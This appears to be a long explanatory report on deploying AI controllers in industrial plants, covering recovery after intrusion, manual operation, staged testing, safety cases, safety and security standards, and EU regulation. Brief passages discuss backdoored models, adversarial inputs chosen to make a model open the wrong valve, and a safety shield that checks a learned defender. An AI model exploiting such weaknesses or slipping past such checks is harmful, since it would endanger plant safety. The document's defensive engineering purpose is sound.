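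CISA and its partners recommend backing up operating system settings, application software, data and the controllers' programs. They also recommend keeping licensed engineering software on site, along with documents that explain how the controls should behave. The guidance covers OT in general, so a plant that uses AI also needs to back up the model, the data used to build it and the exact versions of its libraries, since old versions may no longer be available to download.

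A backup may also fail when the plant needs it. In Christopher's survey, 66% of respondents had OT backup or recovery procedures in their continuity plans, but only 33% tested or simulated recovery. CISA and its partners suggest testing backups on a spare system. If there isn't one, staff can compare the files' digital fingerprints with saved values or use engineering software to compare a backup with the running program.

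To check the AI, engineers can rerun saved readings through it, as they would after a software update, and compare the answers with those from before 10 March. Matching answers don't rule out a backdoor.

The AI can return in stages once the company has closed the intruder's way in, replaced every password and key the server held, and checked the restored system. It could run in shadow mode for two weeks, then control the pump within a narrow range of water levels. The plant manager should approve each stage, because the vendor has an interest in a quick return. If nobody finds out how the intruder got in, it seems safest to let the AI give advice but not control the pump.

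### Can people run the plant by hand?

If the simple controller can't be trusted either, people have to take over. In SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. This is the finding cited earlier from The IT Nerd, which took it from a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition.

*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of security staff about whether critical processes could keep producing safely for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Of the respondents, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. These answers measure what staff believe, and many were unsure, so they don't show that the other 85% of plants would fail.

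Senior executives were much more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's IT, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a while. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives responded. Seven security vendors, some of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks, sponsored the main survey.

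In 2023, 56% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey had a documented and rehearsed plan for reduced or manual operation. In another SANS survey, 61% of water facilities had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked. These older results look better, but their criteria were easier to meet because they didn't specify 48 hours, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

Even 48 hours may be too short. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey kept a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) describes a crippled software system at Collins Aerospace that caused flight delays and cancellations for weeks.

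Running a system manually for a long time requires a lot of people. Suppose one operator normally watches five pumping stations from a control room, but each station needs its own operator when run by hand. Covering all five with 12-hour shifts takes ten people a day. A company with exactly ten qualified people could do this for two days, but by the second week they would be exhausted.

A two-hour drill won't reveal this problem, and many drills leave out the people who would do the work. Zorz reports that company IT security staff are required to attend 83% of the executives' industrial drills, but plant managers and frontline operators only 58%. SANS recommends testing plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*).

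### How reliance on AI erodes manual skills

At the ENEOS plant, the AI has for more than four years made the valve adjustments that operators used to make about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. If 10% of a plant's operators are replaced each year, after four years about 34% of the staff will never have done the job by hand, and the rest will be badly out of practice.

The AI is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, so operators may have to take over when the job is hardest. They may also not understand what the AI has been doing, as happened during the ENEOS trial.

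Medicine offers some direct evidence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to help them find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

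Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and it costs fairly little. A plant with three shifts a day has about 90 shifts a month. If each of its four crews works one of them without the AI, the plant gives up about 4% of the AI's savings. New operators should learn the manual method before they use the AI. Both measures work only where people can do the job by hand.

### Should software respond automatically?

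People are often slow to notice an attack. Zorz reports that organisations in the 2026 SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Software could respond much sooner, but it might cut off something the plant needs.

ADS-OT, proposed in October 2026, is meant to provide the speed without that risk. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose defensive measures, such as recording more traffic, asking for stronger proof of identity or setting up decoy files. The program doesn't control the industrial process.

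The program can't directly observe whether an intruder is present, so it estimates the probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has stolen a vendor's password. A login at an odd hour is 20 times as likely if the password has been stolen, which raises the probability to about 17%. Engineering software then starts on a computer with no scheduled maintenance. If that is also 20 times as likely after a theft, and the two clues are independent, the probability rises to 80%. The program might require a second login factor at 17% and check commands to controllers more strictly at 80%.

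A separate set of fixed rules, called a safety shield, checks every proposal before it takes effect. It forbids active scanning of fragile controllers, unauthorised changes to safety systems, and blocking critical traffic without human approval. If a proposal fails the check, the system falls back on a safe default, such as changing nothing. Ghanem wants the shield to be simpler than the learned program and independent of it, much like the monitor in the Simplex design.

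Ghanem tested ADS-OT on a simulated factory with 74 devices, including 12 programmable logic controllers. The simulated attacker used AI to write a convincing phishing message, stole a login and tried to change a controller's program. The results cover 1,000 attack episodes.

| Defence | Attacks that affected the process | Average time to detect | Average time to contain | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
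| Existing controls | 24.7% | 196 minutes | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Extra monitoring at key points | 13.1% | 134 minutes | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Responses triggered by fixed thresholds | 7.1% | 86 minutes | 145 minutes | 22 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 51 minutes | 90 minutes | 11 |

ADS-OT did best against attacks, but simpler methods achieved most of the improvement. Extra monitoring alone accounts for more than half of the drop from 24.7% to 3.3%, and fixed thresholds for over 80%. The learned program's clearest advantage over fixed thresholds is that it halved false alarms.

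The test also favoured the defender. It assumed that data from the gateways and workstations were reliable, though an intruder might tamper with them, and that the program had been trained on representative attacks. The detection times exclude attacks that a defence never detected. An average of 51 minutes may be too slow against AI attackers, since the models in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Ghanem hasn't tested the system at a working plant and names live test facilities as the next step.

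Ghanem recommends starting with advice only, then automating measures that are easy to reverse and unlikely to affect production. Each measure needs exact limits. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is acceptable, but "block suspicious traffic" is too vague.

This cautious approach seems right. A plant that has practised running without its AI could reasonably go further and automatically block the AI's commands when software detects signs of an intrusion. An intruder might trigger the block on purpose, but at the tall tank this would cost the company only $300 a day. Disconnecting the whole plant could cost far more, so people should still make that decision.

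## Testing, safety evidence and regulation

The water company has to decide how much testing is enough before it lets a learned controller run the pump at its tall tank. A test on the live tank could cause the overflow the company wants to prevent, so engineers start with computer simulations and move towards the real equipment in stages.

### Four stages of testing

In guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners advise operators to test AI first on equipment built for that purpose. Crude tests are useful at the start because engineers can repeat them quickly. More realistic tests with real hardware follow, and the AI should go into the live plant only after it has performed well enough in these tests.

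| Stage | What happens at the tall tank | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI controls a computer model of the tank | Anything the model leaves out, such as a valve that sticks |
| Real hardware, simulated process | The real pump controller receives invented water levels, and its commands go to a computer instead of a pump | Wear, dirt and faults in the real pump and sensors |
| Shadow mode | The AI receives live readings, but its commands have no effect | The consequences of its own commands |
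| Limited operation | The AI runs the pump between 5 and 7 metres while an operator watches | Rare events, other water levels, and what happens once nobody is watching closely |

Engineers can safely test dangerous conditions in a simulator, such as a frozen water-level reading, doubled inflow or a power cut. At 1,000 times real speed, a simulated year takes less than nine hours. But the AI may do well in simulation only because the simulator is simpler than the plant. The neural-network attack detectors that Blakely tested mostly did much worse on a real test loop than on simulated data.

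Testing on real hardware exposes timing and compatibility problems. For example, a pump controller might accept speed settings only in whole percentages, or take two seconds longer than it did in simulation.

A less obvious weakness of shadow mode is that the AI never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Suppose it proposes stopping the pump at 6 p.m., but the ordinary controller keeps pumping. At 7 p.m. the tank is nearly full, so the AI's proposal to stop again looks sensible. If the AI had been in control, the tank would have been low at 7 p.m., just as demand peaked. Two months of shadow mode might never show how the AI copes with such a shortage.

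Limited operation can miss whole seasons. The ENEOS plant's 35-day trial took place in January and February, so it couldn't show how the AI would handle summer heat.

### How many hours without a failure?

Suppose the AI passes every stage without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

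e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

A company needs about 30 million hours of operation without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one per ten million hours, which would take a single unit 3,400 years. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours, and the company needs 47 million hours.

A large fleet accumulates driving hours faster. If 4,000 robotaxis each drive 12 hours a day, they reach 30 million hours in 625 days. But those hours can be fully combined only if the software stays the same. With a new version every month, each version gets 1.44 million hours, which is enough to show a failure rate below one in 480,000 hours. Hours on the previous version are still some evidence, but a retrained model can fail on cases that the old one handled. The hours also have to cover the conditions the cars will meet, and 30 million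 hours in sunny cities provide little evidence of how safely the cars drive in snow.

Engineers avoid this problem by not requiring one component to be so reliable. Suppose the AI lets the water rise too high less than once in 10,000 hours, and a separate safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, the water rises too high and the safety system fails to stop it less than once in ten million hours. To support these figures, the AI has to run for 30,000 hours without a failure, which takes about four months on ten similar tanks, and the safety system has to work 3,000 times in a row.

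But if 1% of the AI's failures also disabled the safety system, the combined failure rate would be about 11 times too high, and testing the two parts separately might not reveal the problem.

### Why random tests say little about an attacker

The 3/n rule describes failures under the conditions of the test. An attacker changes the conditions.

A model that takes ten readings, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ possible input combinations. A computer testing a million random combinations a second would cover about one in three million of them in a year. If only a few combinations make the model open the wrong valve, the test will almost certainly miss them. They may never come up in normal use either, but an attacker who finds one can send it every day.

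An attacker doesn't have to try changes at random. Roy and colleagues found that deliberately chosen changes can cause large errors even when random changes of the same size almost never do.

Security testers have to search for harmful inputs as an attacker would. CISA and its partners recommend regular assessments of this kind for AI systems. A test report should specify what the testers could do, for example: "Two people with a copy of the model could alter three readings by up to 5%. In 80 hours they found no way to raise the water above 9.4 metres." This is useful evidence, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, because a better team or a new technique might succeed.

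A hard limit gives stronger evidence of safety than a test attack that fails. If a small program rejects every target level above 9 metres, no input to the AI can get a higher target past it. Testers can concentrate on that program and on ways around it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Test results can serve as evidence, but a safety case must also state a claim and give an argument for why the evidence justifies it.

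In the earlier tank example, the control system lets the water rise too high once every 10 years, and the float switch fails one time in 100.

- **Claim:** the tank overflows less than once in 500 years.
- **Evidence:** operating records for the control system and test records for the switch.
- **Argument:** an overflow requires both to fail, and they fail independently, so it happens about once in 1,000 years.

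A reviewer then finds that the control system and the switch share a power supply, and that 5% of control failures also disable the switch. At that rate, the tank would overflow about once in 168 years. The test records are still correct, but the claim is false because the argument was wrong. The company can separate the power supplies or make a weaker claim.

The evidence deserves the same suspicion. An engineer could lift the float 300 times in an afternoon without a failure and, by the 3/n rule, show a failure rate below one in 100. But that rate would apply to a clean switch on a dry day, and wouldn't show whether the float still moves after two years in the tank.

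A good safety case also makes updates easier. If the argument relies on the float switch and a simple monitor, the company can retrain the AI without replacing most of the evidence, whereas an argument that relies on the AI's test results has to be reviewed again for every new version.

Preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. People may be tempted to assume the same about an AI that has run for four years without trouble. One defence is to pay someone outside the project to look for reasons why the system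 might not be safe.

### IEC 61508 and IEC 62443

The two main families of international standards in this field for industry are IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, and IEC 62443, which covers the security of industrial control systems. Both use levels from 1 to 4, but these are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| Level | IEC 61508: dangerous failures of a safety function in continuous use | IEC 62443: what the system should resist |
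|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than one in 100,000 hours | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Fewer than one in a million hours | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | Fewer than one in ten million hours | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Fewer than one in 100 million hours | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation |

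Safety levels cannot be converted into security levels, or the reverse. A safety controller can meet safety level 3 and still accept a new program from anyone on the network, and a controller that can resist skilled attackers may still break down every month.

For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as the float switch, IEC 61508 instead limits the chance that it fails when needed, from one in 10 at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

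IEC 61508 calls for stricter software development methods at higher safety integrity levels, rather than proof of reliability from 3,400 years of running the software. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults come from design mistakes. The methods depend on engineers being able to write down what the program should do and trace each requirement to the code. Engineers can't do this tracing for a learned model, which has no line of code for "recognise a worn bearing". The 2010 edition mentions AI in its list of software techniques only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against it at levels 2 to 4.

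Under IEC 62443, engineers divide the plant's network into zones, set a target security level for each, and compare that target with the level the equipment can support and the level the installation achieves. A controller capable of level 3 may achieve less than level 1 if the installer leaves the default password in place.

Safety and security standards overlap. Under IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, engineers should also analyse the security threat if they find during hazard analysis that a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable. After the Trisis attack on a refinery's safety controllers, it is hard to argue that such acts are unforeseeable at a large plant.

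### What newer standards add for AI, cars and aircraft

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the document that deals most directly with AI and functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The float switch at the tall tank is a conventional safety function, which is by far the easiest of the three to justify.

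TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks without setting requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, engineers are meant to use the series together with existing functional safety standards. The British standards body, BSI, notes that the series also discusses in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The series was still in progress in 2026. Comments on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April.

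CISA and its partners say that current AI standards mostly suit IT settings. A plant operator buying an AI controller therefore can't rely on a certificate alone to show that it is safe and secure.

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, deals mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A learned model can fail to recognise a pedestrian without having a fault in this sense. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and adds guidance on errors that come from the model or its training data.

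The automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to list what an attacker might damage, identify possible attack routes, and rate each by its impact and feasibility. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. Rating feasibility avoids the need to invent a probability of attack, but the ratings are still judgements.

UN Regulation 155, the companion to the update rules in Regulation 156, makes security a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have a system for managing security risks throughout a vehicle's life, and monitor for and respond to attacks after the vehicle goes on sale. In the European Union, the regulation has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. Neither ISO/SAE 21434 nor Regulation 155 specifies how well a model must resist misleading road signs.

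Aviation regulation is moving more cautiously. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The notice proposes methods for showing that machine learning is trustworthy when it assists people or works alongside them. It doesn't cover more autonomous systems. EASA planned a further proposal to apply the methods to particular parts of aviation.

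### EU duties and the dates now in force

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI safety components. Those duties were to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network.

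| AI safety component in | AI Act's high-risk duties | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating or electricity supply, or road traffic management | Apply directly from 2 December 2027 | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Doesn't apply |
| Machinery | Come through new requirements in machinery law, due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
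| Cars and certified aircraft | Come through vehicle and aviation law | Doesn't apply |

The July law also changed what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

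The water plant's maintenance model probably falls outside this definition, because a wrong forecast usually causes nothing worse than a broken pump. The learned controller at the tall tank is a harder case because it is meant to save electricity, but an overflow could hurt someone. The definition doesn't specify whether to take the float switch into account, so the company would be wise to assume that the controller qualifies.

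Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement specifically covers protection against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Organisations that use the systems also have duties, such as monitoring them and keeping their logs for at least six months.

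A supplier that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, expects that machinery manufacturers in principle won't need a separate AI Act assessment. Team-NB, an association of the organisations that assess medical devices, points out that these devices stay directly under the AI Act. That may change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove them from the high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*.

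A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect some municipal water companies. The exemption gives suppliers a reason not to change a model. A supplier that retrains its model to resist an attack might have to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly, or else meet all the duties.

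The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess security risks, including risks to users' health and safety, and to fix flaws for as long as they expect the product to be in use. This support must last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A controller that will run for 20 years should therefore get much longer support, though manufacturers have some room to argue about what users can expect. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them.

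One duty already applies, even to those older products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month.

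The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act can both apply to a product such as an AI controller for a water network. If the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection the AI Act requires, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately, because security measures such as signed updates and strong passwords don't show that the AI can run a pump correctly.

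### One assessment or two?

Safety and security teams often examine the same equipment separately, but there are good reasons for them to work together. A safety case that assumes genuine sensor readings is invalid if anyone on the network can forge them. A security measure can also create a hazard; for example, a screen lock can keep an operator from the controls. Teams that don't talk may each assume the other has dealt with such problems. Joint work also saves effort, and EU law allows a manufacturer of high-risk AI to include its Cyber Resilience Act risk assessment in the one that another law requires.

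The arguments for keeping safety and security assessments separate are mostly about evidence. Ten years of records on a float switch will still be useful next year, but a newly published attack can make a security test out of date overnight. If that test is part of one large certificate, the plant may have to reopen the whole certificate or, worse, delay the patch. In a combined assessment, people are also tempted to assign attacks a probability so that they fit the safety calculation, which makes the result look far more precise than it is. The two assessments need different skills as well, since someone who can estimate how often a valve sticks may not know how an intruder could reach it.

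Separate assessments with a shared list of assumptions seem the best compromise. The safety and security teams keep their own methods and evidence, but both must be told of any change that affects an item on the list. For the tall tank, the list would include the 30-second response time used to set the switching level at 9.4 metres. If the security team adds a gateway that delays each reading by two seconds, the safety team has to lower the switching level to 9.36 metres before the gateway goes live.
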